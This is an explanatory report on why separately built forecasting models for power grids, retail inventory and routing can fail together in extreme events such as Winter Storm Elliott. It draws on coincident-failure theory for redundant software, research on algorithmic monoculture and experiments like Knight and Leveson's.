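# Learned forecasting and control models failing together during extreme events

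## What these models do and what it means for them to fail together

Grid operators, retailers, delivery firms and vehicle fleets have to act before they know what their customers will want. A large power plant can take many hours to start, and goods a shop orders today may take three weeks to arrive. These organisations therefore forecast demand and conditions, mostly with models fitted to past data, such as how much electricity people used on earlier cold mornings, what a shop sold last November, or how long a road took to drive on other Fridays. These models work well on ordinary days but are least reliable on days unlike any in the records.

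One operator can usually get through such a day because somebody else has power or stock to spare. It is worse if many operators, each with its own model and staff, make errors in the same direction on the same day. This may have happened during the COVID-19 lockdowns and the winter storms Uri (2021), Elliott (2022) and Fern (2026). It is hard to establish whether the models failed together, because a storm can raise demand everywhere and freeze power plants even when the forecasts are good.

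### From a forecast to an action

A grid operator has to keep electricity supply equal to load, the power that customers draw at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Plants with high start-up costs or long minimum running times cannot follow the load from hour to hour, so the operator has to commit them ahead of time, based on a forecast (LibreTexts, *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities*). PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, schedules the cheapest set of generators that covers the next day's forecast load plus a reserve. In New England, ISO-NE publishes a forecast at 5:30 and 9:30 on the morning before delivery, and at 17:00 it commits extra plants if the schedule appears to leave too little capacity (ISO-NE, 2024). On the day itself, operators adjust generation every few minutes, according to the US energy regulator FERC. But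 they can only use plants that are already running or can start quickly, so it is hard to make up for a day-ahead forecast that was too low.

PJM also uses its short-term forecast to decide whether to approve maintenance outages (PJM, 2023). A forecast that is too low can therefore leave an operator with too few plants scheduled and too many out for maintenance. A forecast that is too high costs money instead. *Jeff House* (2017), a profile of a forecaster at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), explains that a utility may have to sell surplus power cheaply if it forecasts too high, or buy power at a premium if it forecasts too low.

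Shops use similar logic to turn forecasts into orders. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the report of a winning entry in an inventory contest called VN2, describes a rule for a shop that reviews its stock weekly and waits two full weeks for a delivery. The model forecasts sales for the next three weeks. The shop uses the first two forecasts to estimate how much stock will be left when a new order arrives, then orders enough to raise that amount to a target for week three. For example, a shop with 50 units in stock, 40 more on order and forecast sales of 30 a week expects to have 30 units left after two weeks. If its target is 45, it orders 15. But if customers buy 60 a week, the shop runs out halfway through the second week, and an order placed today won't arrive until the third.

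Retailers hold safety stock against this. In *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark that scores forecasts by the service they produce, every forecast feeds the same "order-up-to" rule, which orders the difference between a target level and the stock on hand or on its way. The target covers expected demand over the delivery time and the interval between reviews, plus safety stock, which grows with the spread of demand and with the service level the planner wants. Planners normally estimate the spread from past data too, so safety stock sized on ordinary weeks offers little protection in a week unlike any in that data. At Amazon's scale, a change of a few percentage points in the overall forecast amounts to several warehouses' worth of products, according to an executive quoted by Amazon Science.

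Routing is the simplest of the three cases. The software predicts how many minutes each stretch of road will take and picks the route with the smallest total. If every prediction is 20% too low, the van arrives late but still takes the fastest route. But if the software underestimates the time for just one stretch, such as a bridge that has iced over, it may send the van that way when another route would be faster.

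### One load model, step by step

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned utility that supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven southeastern states. Its seasonal assessment forecasts peak load and available supply for a whole winter. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets US grid reliability standards (NERC), describes the model TVA used for this assessment.

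The model is really 24 models, one for each hour of the day. Each is a regression, an equation whose coefficients TVA estimates from the previous three years of data. In outline, the equation for 8 a.m. has this form:

*load at 8 a.m. = base level + calendar effects + b × temperature now + c × temperature over the past 72 hours*

The calendar effects cover holidays, the day of the week, the month and the year. The current temperature is a weighted average over the region's five largest cities: Memphis, Nashville, Huntsville, Chattanooga and Knoxville. The 72-hour term is also a weighted average, with recent hours counting for more. It accounts for the heat and cold that buildings store, which make the third freezing morning in a row differ from the first. The coefficient *b*, which matters most in a storm, is the number of megawatts that each further degree adds or removes.

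TVA then runs the fitted equations on hourly temperatures going back to 1960 to estimate the load that each past day's weather would put on today's system, and builds a probability distribution from the results. For the winter of 2022–23, it estimated a normal peak of 30,295 MW and an extreme peak of 34,363 MW, slightly above the standing winter record of 33,352 MW. TVA counted 33,079 MW of supply, 1,284 MW short of the extreme peak, and had about 1,626 MW of load management (paying or asking customers to use less) available.

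This design is sensible, and the decades of extra temperatures strengthen it, but it still depends on recent data. The list includes the very cold mornings of past decades, but the response to them, *b*, still comes from the last three years, however mild those were. TVA also assumed that the most extreme winter weather would come in January, but Elliott came in December.

TVA uses a separate 10-day forecast, not this seasonal model, to schedule plants from one day to the next. TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* (2023) lists software named Itron and Tesla among its load forecasting tools. A failure of the day-ahead forecast therefore does not prove that the seasonal model failed, or vice versa.

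### Why a regression counts as a learned model

A learned model is any model whose parameters are estimated from past data, from a linear regression to a neural network. This broad definition matches practice. New York's grid operator, NYISO, combines neural networks with linear regressions fitted by ordinary least squares, and estimates both from the same history of load and weather. PJM has neural networks and a tool that searches for similar past days. *Diagnosing Changes in Zonal Load Response to Temperature and Irradiance*, an analysis of 75 US grid areas, uses the same inputs to fit a linear regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

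The methods behave differently when conditions fall outside the range of their data. A linear regression extends its line, decision trees stay flat at roughly the last value they were fitted to, and a search for similar days returns a day that only loosely resembles the current one. This report treats them together because none of them has data on what happens in those conditions. Regressions also belong here because many operators rely on them.

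People are also part of the system. PJM's dispatchers choose among models and modify the forecast throughout their shifts. The forecast in an official record is often a blend of model output, purchased weather data and human judgement, and an error may come from any of these.

### Two ways for the world to leave the data

Distribution shift covers two different problems. The conditions in which a model is used may differ from those in the data it was fitted to, or outcomes may depend on those conditions differently than they did in that data.

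In the first case, the inputs are rare. On 23 December 2022 the average temperature across TVA's system fell to 3°F (−16°C), the lowest since February 1996, so a model fitted to the previous three years had no comparable morning in its data. This matters because load does not rise by the same amount with every degree. PJM's chart of weekday load shows a slope of about 400 MW per degree Fahrenheit in one temperature range and about 2,600 in another. In severe cold, heat pumps can't supply enough heat and homes fall back on electric resistance heating. FERC and NERC estimate that the resulting hourly demand at −10°F is up to four times its level at freezing point.

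In the second case, the inputs look normal but their relation to the output has changed. A mild Tuesday in a lockdown has the same calendar entry and temperature as any other mild Tuesday, but the offices are shut. More records of cold weather would not help, because the old Tuesdays are misleading. The change can also be gradual. PJM's April load curves from 2016 to 2023 show midday load falling as households add rooftop solar panels. Regular refitting can keep up with that drift, but not with a lockdown that begins within a week.

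### What an average error hides

Forecasters usually report accuracy as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). They take the absolute difference between the forecast and actual values for each hour or day, divide it by the actual value, and average the results. Many grid operators aim for a MAPE of about 3% or less.

If a forecast's error is 2% on 364 days of the year and 15% on the other day, its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the year is 2.04%. The day on which the operator may have had to cut customers off raises the yearly figure by only 0.04 percentage points. Figures from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, show the same effect over a shorter period. ERCOT (2023) reports a day-ahead MAPE for wind power of 5.07% during the four days of Winter Storm Elliott and 3.6% for that December as a whole. If each day counts equally, the other 27 days averaged about 3.4%,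 so the storm raised the monthly figure by only about 0.2 percentage points.

ERCOT had already changed how it pays for wind forecasts for these reasons. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago, 2021) describes contracts that reward vendors for accuracy in hours when wind output drops steeply or usually poses a risk, rather than for their average accuracy over the month.

MAPE's second defect here is that it discards the sign of the error. Two neighbouring operators can help each other if one forecasts 8% too high and the other 8% too low. They can't if both forecast 8% too low, but their MAPE is the same in both cases. Joint failure therefore depends on shared error, meaning errors by different operators that have the same sign and occur on the same days.

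### Four routes to a joint failure

Engineers call it common-mode failure when supposedly independent units fail at the same time from a shared cause. Two backup pumps are no safer than one if the same flood disables both. Forecasting models have at least four possible shared causes of failure, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

One possible cause is a shared gap in past data. FERC and NERC found that most of the grid operators they examined after Winter Storm Elliott fitted their models to three years of history. If operators in the same region use windows of the same length, their data will lack the same cold mornings, even if they built their models independently. If this is the cause, models with a longer or more varied history should do better during the event.

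Models can also fail together because they share an upstream input, most importantly the weather forecast. PJM blends forecasts from three weather vendors and adjusts the weights according to their performance, which guards against one vendor's mistake but not against a mistake that all three make. A sound load model can still produce a bad forecast if the temperature it receives is ten degrees too high. In that case, rerunning the model with the actual weather, called a backcast, should remove most of the error.

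Operators may also use the same vendor or the same model, a condition often called monoculture. Transpower's *Evaluating options to improve the system operator load forecast* shows New Zealand's grid operator considering a load model called TESLA, apparently from TVA's supplier. Methods also spread through meetings. An undated Itron page about its own event describes representatives of 11 US and Canadian grid operators meeting at a yearly summit and agreeing on best practice. These examples establish a common source but not a common error, because each customer fits the software to its own load. A useful test would be whether one vendor's clients make more similar errors than neighbours who use different vendors.

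The last way these models can fail together is through operators' reactions to one another. TVA planned to meet unexpectedly high demand by buying power from the market. That plan fails if its neighbours have also under-forecast demand and try to buy power on the same morning. A similar problem arises when retailers all reorder from one factory after a shortage, or when navigation software sends many drivers down the same side street. In these cases trouble should spread from one operator to the next, and modest errors can add up to a large failure.

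### Telling model failure from a bad storm

Suppose every operator in a region forecasts a record peak correctly and still runs short. That is a shared shock, with no model error in it. Suppose instead that the forecasts are right, the scheduled plants are sufficient, and the plants freeze. That is a physical failure. A claim of joint model failure needs more than a bad day across a wide area, and four checks separate the cases reasonably well:

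1. Did several operators miss in the same direction on the same days, and by clearly more than they usually do?
2. Does the error survive a backcast? If it shrinks to its normal size, the weather forecast was at fault, which is still a joint failure but not one of the load models.
3. Did any operator have a private reason for its miss?
4. Would a correct forecast have changed the outcome, by bringing more plants into service that would then have worked?

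ERCOT's experience in Elliott shows why the third and fourth are needed. Its load forecasts were too low on the same days as those of grid operators further east, partly because a software update had made its in-house models subtract the usual holiday reduction twice. That fault was specific to ERCOT, though a chart of the forecast errors would not show this. The vendor models it switched to were also too low, and the cold front had arrived earlier and harder than the weather forecasts indicated, so part of the error was shared. ERCOT had enough plants in reserve throughout, so its forecast error led to no load shedding, the deliberate cutting-off of customers to keep the grid from collapsing.

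Load shedding also makes forecast error harder to measure, because recorded load excludes the power that disconnected customers would have used. For Uri, ERCOT gives a recorded hourly peak of 69,812 MW and a backcast of 76,819 MW for the peak without load shedding. A forecast of 72,000 MW would be too high compared with the recorded peak but too low compared with the backcast. The backcast is the fairer comparison, but it is an estimate for weather in which load estimates are least certain.

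## Theory: why separately built models can miss on the same days

Two grid operators with separate staff, separate software and no contact can still badly under-forecast demand on the same day more often than they would if their errors were independent. If each does so on one day in fifty, independent errors would produce a joint miss once in 2,500 days on average. The theory of why joint misses can be more common comes from safety-critical software. Engineers in that field gave one specification to several isolated teams, ran the resulting programs side by side and took a majority vote, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Most of the theory also applies to forecasting.

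### Days that are difficult for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that competent people might write to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on input x. In forecasting, x is a day, with its weather, its place in the calendar and people's habits at the time. A miss here means under-forecasting load badly, say by more than 5%, so θ(x) is the chance that a competently built model misses on such a day.

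On any given day, two builders who work in isolation miss independently of each other, so both miss with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which kind of day is coming, so the overall risk is the average of θ(x)² over all days, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

*P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)*

The term (E[θ])² is the joint risk obtained by multiplying the two models' individual risks. Variance is never negative, so the true joint risk is at least this large, and the two are equal only if all days are equally difficult. The derivation assumes that the builders share no data, staff or code, so any excess arises only because some days are harder than others for both models.

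Suppose θ is 0.01 on 99% of days and 0.8 on the remaining 1%. Each operator then misses on 1.79% of days. The table gives the chance that every operator in a group misses on the same day.

| Operators | With difficult days | If misses were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0065 | 0.00032 | about 20 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0000000018 | about 1.8 million |

Two operators miss together about once every five months. If their misses were independent, this would happen about once every eight or nine years. Going from two operators to five only halves the joint risk, because almost all of it comes from the 1% of days that are difficult, and on those days the chance that all five miss is about 0.33 (0.8⁵). Under independence, five operators would miss together about once in 1.5 million years.

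Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain the result in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). One program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult, and a difficult input makes a second failure more likely. In the example, learning that one operator has missed raises the probability of a difficult day from 1% to 45%, and the probability that its neighbour has also missed from 1.8% to 36%.

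Even programs that rarely fail can fail together more often than independent programs would, and how much more often depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the varying difficulty it took seventeen programs.

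If more than half of all models fail on some input, adding models to a vote makes a failed majority more likely. On a difficult day in the example, a single operator misses with probability 0.8, but at least three out of five miss with probability 0.94. This matters for a grid because one operator with an accurate forecast can't necessarily supply four whose forecasts left them short of power.

The 0.8 is an illustration. Measuring θ(x) would require many independently built models of the same system on the same day, which Littlewood and colleagues consider unrealistic for a new development outside experiments. Programs in a voting system also all receive the same input, while each grid operator has its own weather. If extreme cold reached two operators on unrelated days, multiplying their separate failure probabilities would be correct again, so the result applies to operators only to the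 extent that one storm or lockdown covers them all. Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the mix of inputs stays constant, but the mix of days an operator faces can change. If difficult days doubled to 2% of the total, the joint risk for two operators would double to 0.013 without a change in either model.

Separate teams are also unlikely to work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that they often have the same education and reference books, and receive the same corrections to their specification. These shared influences can make failures coincide more often, but they also remove mistakes, so complete isolation isn't always best. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs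 more alike. Forecasters probably face this trade-off too. If every operator in a region adds Winter Storm Elliott to its training data, each model should do better in the next similar storm, but the errors that remain may be more alike.

### Using deliberately different methods

The formula changes if the builders use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The chance that one model of each kind misses is then:

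*P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)*

The covariance is positive if the same days tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if one method tends to do well on days when the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, the joint risk can be lower than it would be under independence.

For example, one model might be fitted to twenty years of data and another to the last few weeks. Only the long record includes severe cold, but it reflects old habits, while the recent data reflect current ones. Suppose 98% of days are ordinary, 1% are extremely cold and 1% are disrupted by something like a lockdown. Each model misses with probability 0.01 on ordinary days. The long-record model misses with probability 0.1 on extremely cold days and 0.8 on disrupted days. For the recent-data model, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

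Two operators that both use the long record miss together on 0.66% of days, and so do two that both use recent data. If one uses the long record and the other uses recent data, they miss together on 0.17% of days. Mixing methods therefore removes about three quarters of the joint misses, but they are still nearly five times as frequent as they would be if the misses were independent, because both methods miss more often on unusual days than on ordinary ones. To get below the independent rate, each method would have to do about as well on the other's difficult days as it does on ordinary days. Littlewood and colleagues mention one data set with a negative correlation between methods, from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and call it rather contrived.

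Littlewood and Miller's advice to spread methods as evenly as possible applies only when the methods are about equally reliable, since a very different but much worse model can raise the joint risk. It also applies only to systems that work as long as one component works. For a system that needs two out of three components, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule, and one can construct cases in which a mixed trio does worse than three models built by one method. A power grid in a storm may be closer to this case, because it often needs several operators to have power to spare.

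Two models that run on different software can still do badly on the same days if both learned from the same three mild winters. To reduce the risk of both failing in a cold snap, training one of them on a different period would probably help more than changing its algorithm.

### Why the misses go in the same direction

The difficulty function gives only the chance of a bad under-forecast. A simplified heating curve can explain why so many models would under-forecast together.

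In a hypothetical region, load is 30,000 MW at 20°F, and each degree colder adds 300 MW until load reaches 31,500 MW at 15°F. Below 15°F, resistance heating takes over from heat pumps, and each degree adds 500 MW. The coldest day in any model's training data was 15°F. When the temperature falls to 3°F during a storm, the true load is 31,500 + 12 × 500 = 37,500 MW.

A linear regression continues the slope of 300 and forecasts 35,100 MW, 2,400 MW too low. A decision-tree model stays at about 31,500 MW, 6,000 MW too low, and a search for the most similar past day makes roughly the same error. These three methods have little in common mathematically, but all forecast too low because none has data on the steeper part of the curve.

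Having several operators each fit their own regression doesn't help much. Their slopes will differ somewhat, say between 280 and 330 MW per degree, which makes their forecasts at 3°F between 2,640 and 2,040 MW too low. The forecasts differ from each other by at most 600 MW, but all of them miss by more than 2,000 MW because every regression lacks the same part of the curve.

The two errors have the same sign only if the curve gets steeper. If it flattened to 100 MW per degree, perhaps because most heaters were already running at full power, the true load would be 32,700 MW. The regression would be 2,400 MW too high and the tree model 1,200 MW too low, so the errors would partly cancel. A model with a curved temperature term can also overshoot in severe cold, and a dispatcher who remembers an earlier storm may raise the forecast by hand. Shared under-forecasts are likely in a region with a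 lot of electric heating, but extrapolation alone doesn't guarantee them.

In a lockdown the models' shared error has the opposite sign, because every model that still expects offices and factories to be open will forecast too high for those buildings.

### How the megawatts add up

What matters to an interconnected region is the sum of its operators' errors. Take four operators whose day-ahead errors each have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 3,000 MW. For n operators with standard deviation σ, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the sum is:

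*σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))*

If four operators' forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 3,000 MW and are independent, their total error has a standard deviation of 3,000 × √4 = 6,000 MW. The total grows more slowly than the number of operators because forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the total rises to 3,000 × √(4 × 3.4), or about 11,000 MW. Perfect correlation would give 12,000 MW, so a correlation of 0.8 removes most of the benefit of pooling.

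The effect on reliability is larger than these figures suggest. Suppose the four operators together hold 12,000 MW in reserve against forecast error, and their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the errors were independent, their total would exceed the reserve on the low side about 2.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, that would happen about 14% of the time, six times as often.

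Averaging across operators removes only the part of each operator's error that the others don't share. With sixteen operators and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average error is 750 MW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it can't fall below about 2,700 MW, however many operators join.

Correlations calculated over a whole year can mislead planners in the same way as a yearly average error. On ordinary days, errors come largely from local causes and may correlate at only 0.2, and the formula then gives a combined standard deviation of about 7,600 MW. A region that sized its reserves on that figure would have too little in reserve if the correlation rose to 0.8 in a storm. Measuring how much real operators' errors moved together in the storms of 2022 and 2026 would require their forecast records.

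The standard deviation also leaves out any average error that all the forecasts share. If the four operators all use the linear regression from the heating example, each forecast is 2,400 MW too low at 3°F. Together the operators are 9,600 MW short before any random error, and pooling among the four cannot reduce that shortfall.

### Monoculture without a storm

So far the operators have used separately built models. A monoculture, in which everyone uses the same model, seems obviously dangerous in a storm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can also do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

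In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every buyer gets the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms buy the ranking, the firm that hires second gets the vendor's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it could reassess everyone still available and might find a good candidate whom the vendor had ranked too low. When the vendor's algorithm is only slightly more accurate than a human evaluator, this second assessment can help more than the extra accuracy. Yet at some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither bought it.

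The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of noisy ranking, but not in all. In the common Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With fifteen candidates and one kind of noise, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor. The harm can also be small, as in an example with three candidates where the two firms together lost about 4%.

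The part about harm in normal times mostly doesn't apply to load forecasting. When a firm hires someone, the other firm can no longer hire that person, but an operator that forecasts tomorrow's load accurately takes nothing from its neighbour. Operators become rivals only when they act on their forecasts and compete for something scarce, such as emergency power in a storm.

The argument about incentives carries over better. An operator that chooses the model with the lowest average error on its own system has little reason to consider how closely its errors match its neighbours'. If the most accurate product is also the most popular, each purchase can be sensible for the operator and still raise the risk for the region.

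Kleinberg and Raghavan also leave out what happens after the first round of decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models act as agents and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day, the agents agreed to as extreme a degree as the earlier theory would predict, but how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules and institutions. Similarly, a shared model could cause a joint error in a grid or supply chain on the first day, and prices and emergency procedures could then determine how quickly the error fades.

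### The case against worrying about monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger is smaller than many scholars think. Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring theorem, so the paper is partly a reassessment by one of the people who raised the concern. It deals mainly with hiring, and its arguments do not all apply equally well to infrastructure.

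The best-known objection to monoculture is that if one employer's algorithm rejects a person, every employer's will. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm may change who is left without work but not how many people are. This reply doesn't apply to a power grid, where the number of shortages isn't fixed. If five operators under-forecast at once, the region is short of more power than if only one does, and no one has a matching gain.

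Another reply is that separate models were never independent. Hiring algorithms learn from overlapping data and human managers share biases, so using a variety of algorithms offers less protection than the theory assumes. The same is true of load models, as the heating curve shows. This reply weakens the case against a single shared model, but only because separate models may fail together too.

Hedden and Raghavan found in simulations that a shared system can beat a variety of separate ones if it is an ensemble, a combination of several models, that pools all their information. Their simulated firms hired from 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of each candidate's value. Firms did worst when they all used one ordinary estimate, better when they used independent estimates, and best when they all used the average of those independent estimates, even though they then all relied on the same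 ranking.

But the noise in those simulations was independent across estimates, and averaging reduces only that kind of error. In the heating example, the average of the regression and the tree model is 4,200 MW too low at 3°F, which is worse than the regression alone.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooked. They cite a result that, if firms can choose their own tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. A retailer might similarly profit from a better forecast, but a grid operator has less opportunity because it is responsible for one area and can't take over its neighbour's customers.

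The objection they find most persuasive is that monoculture discourages exploration. An algorithm that always picks what looks best may drop a good option after a few unlucky results and never correct the mistake. In their simulation of a repeated choice between two options, groups that learned separately identified the better one more often than a population that shared all its information.

This concern hardly applies to load forecasting, because the operator sees the day's actual load whatever it forecast. It is more serious for retail and routing. A shop that doesn't stock a product can't learn how well it would sell there, and routing software gets no travel times from a road that none of its vehicles use. If every firm uses the same model, they may all lack data on the same products and roads, and they may need those products and roads when an emergency makes the usual ones unavailable.

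### What more models cannot supply

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether models that learn from the same data can be trained so that their errors don't coincide. They considered models that give yes-or-no answers, and found that the probability of every model in a group getting the same case wrong depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in training, such as the random starting values of a neural network. Retraining on the same data with new random values can correct them. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for learning methods that are stable, meaning that runs with the same random values give the same answer on almost any sample of data. Let q be the chance that a single model gets a given case wrong, and let ρ now be the chance that the answer changes with the sample. For most samples, the chance that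 k retrained models all get the case wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this bound is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

The guarantee offers little help on extreme days because it requires q to be below one half, so it doesn't cover a morning that most models get wrong. An ordinary linear regression has no randomness in its training, so fitting it again to the same data gives the same coefficients.

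Other errors come from gaps in the data, and these are harder to fix. If the shared data contains no examples of a rare kind of case, training more models on it adds no evidence about that case. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, reducing the joint risk requires more independent data, in an amount that grows with the logarithm of the reduction. Their theorem doesn't cover forecasts of a quantity such as load, but the reasoning about missing data still applies.

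For example, suppose a certain depth of cold has a 5% chance of occurring in any winter, independently of other winters. The chance that three winters of data contain no such cold is 0.95³, or 86%. If five neighbouring operators use the same three winters, the chance that all of them lack an example is also 86%. If each used a separate set of three winters, that chance would be 46%. With one shared record, halving the 86% takes 13 or 14 more winters, and reducing it to 5% takes nearly 60 winters in total.

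Sixty winters of load data would also have limits, because electricity use on a cold morning in 1985 depended on the insulation and heating systems homes had then. Operators can use old temperature records, as TVA does, but they can't observe how today's customers would have responded to those temperatures. Data from a colder region with similar homes might be more useful than a longer local record.

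Cohen and colleagues also consider models that share a component, such as a base model that each firm adapts to its own needs. If some versions of the component are worse than others, sharing one can only raise the average joint risk compared with training one separately for each firm. The same reasoning suggests that using the same weather forecast can undo much of the benefit of separate load models.

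None of these results establishes how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero depending on the analyst's choices, including the baseline for how much agreement to expect anyway. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows why the baseline matters: two models built in isolation err together far more often than they would if their errors were independent across the whole year, but no more often than expected on days of the same difficulty. A high correlation between two operators' errors therefore can't show whether they share a vendor or merely had the same storm. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to give many models the same cases and record which cases each model gets wrong.

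## Controlled comparisons of independently built models

In several experiments, researchers have tested every model on the same cases. This lets them compare the number of cases on which multiple models fail together with the number expected by chance from the models' individual failure rates.

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether separately written programs fail independently, an assumption that Eckhardt and Lee's formula calls into question. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, had written from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students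 could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given the individual failure rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, where fewer than one such case would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

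Some pairs of programs failed together so often that their failures were almost impossible to reconcile with independence. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Both failed so rarely that, if their failures had been independent, they would most likely never have failed on the same case.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, covered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which they do. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. Load models trained without any very cold mornings have a comparable gap in their data.

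The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of running several versions side by side, and his former students argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

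In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published nearly five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because many of their joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They also found no sign that the UCLA experiment, which used 1,000 test inputs, had tested independence. A NASA study of 20 programs on 921,000 inputs tested independence and also rejected it, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that did the analysis. The reply is one side's account, but it has the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. The point about unrelated faults means that an engineer who reads through two load-forecasting models and finds no common mistake has not ruled out that both will miss at the same time.

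Redundancy still helped in the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the vote would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

The size of the effect in other software is less clear, because the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Michael Lyu, one of the original critics, later co-wrote a paper with Cai and Vouk that still calls the correlation of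 faults a debatable topic (*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*). *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that interest in the subject has recently revived because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply.

### Shared data and shared components

The students shared a specification and some of their education. Learned models can also share training data or a component, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this makes them fail the same people. It divided the observed rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are no more common than independence predicts. For Knight and Leveson's programs, a similar ratio for cases where two or more programs failed together is about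 10.

One experiment by Bommasani and colleagues used US census survey data on 3.6 million people. Separate models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the three models either on one shared sample of people or on separate samples of the same size from the same population. They repeated this with other datasets, including 1,000 German credit records, and with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

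Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, though not in every setting. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples of one population contain much the same information.

The results for shared components were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict from photographs of celebrities whether the person wore earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models built without CLIP failed on the same people more often than those built from it. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built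 from it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Cohen and colleagues that sharing a component can only raise the average joint risk. That proof compares one shared component with separate components of the same kind, while here the models without CLIP also had far less data. Among the models that used CLIP, those that kept it unchanged had more joint failures than those that retrained it for each task. Tests on text gave a similar result, though they measured joint failure only for groups, not individuals. Retailers or grid operators that adapt a shared model to their own data may therefore make less similar errors than those that use it as delivered.

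Large language models from different companies are a harder case because they officially have no component in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left it about the same. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces the spread of the error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

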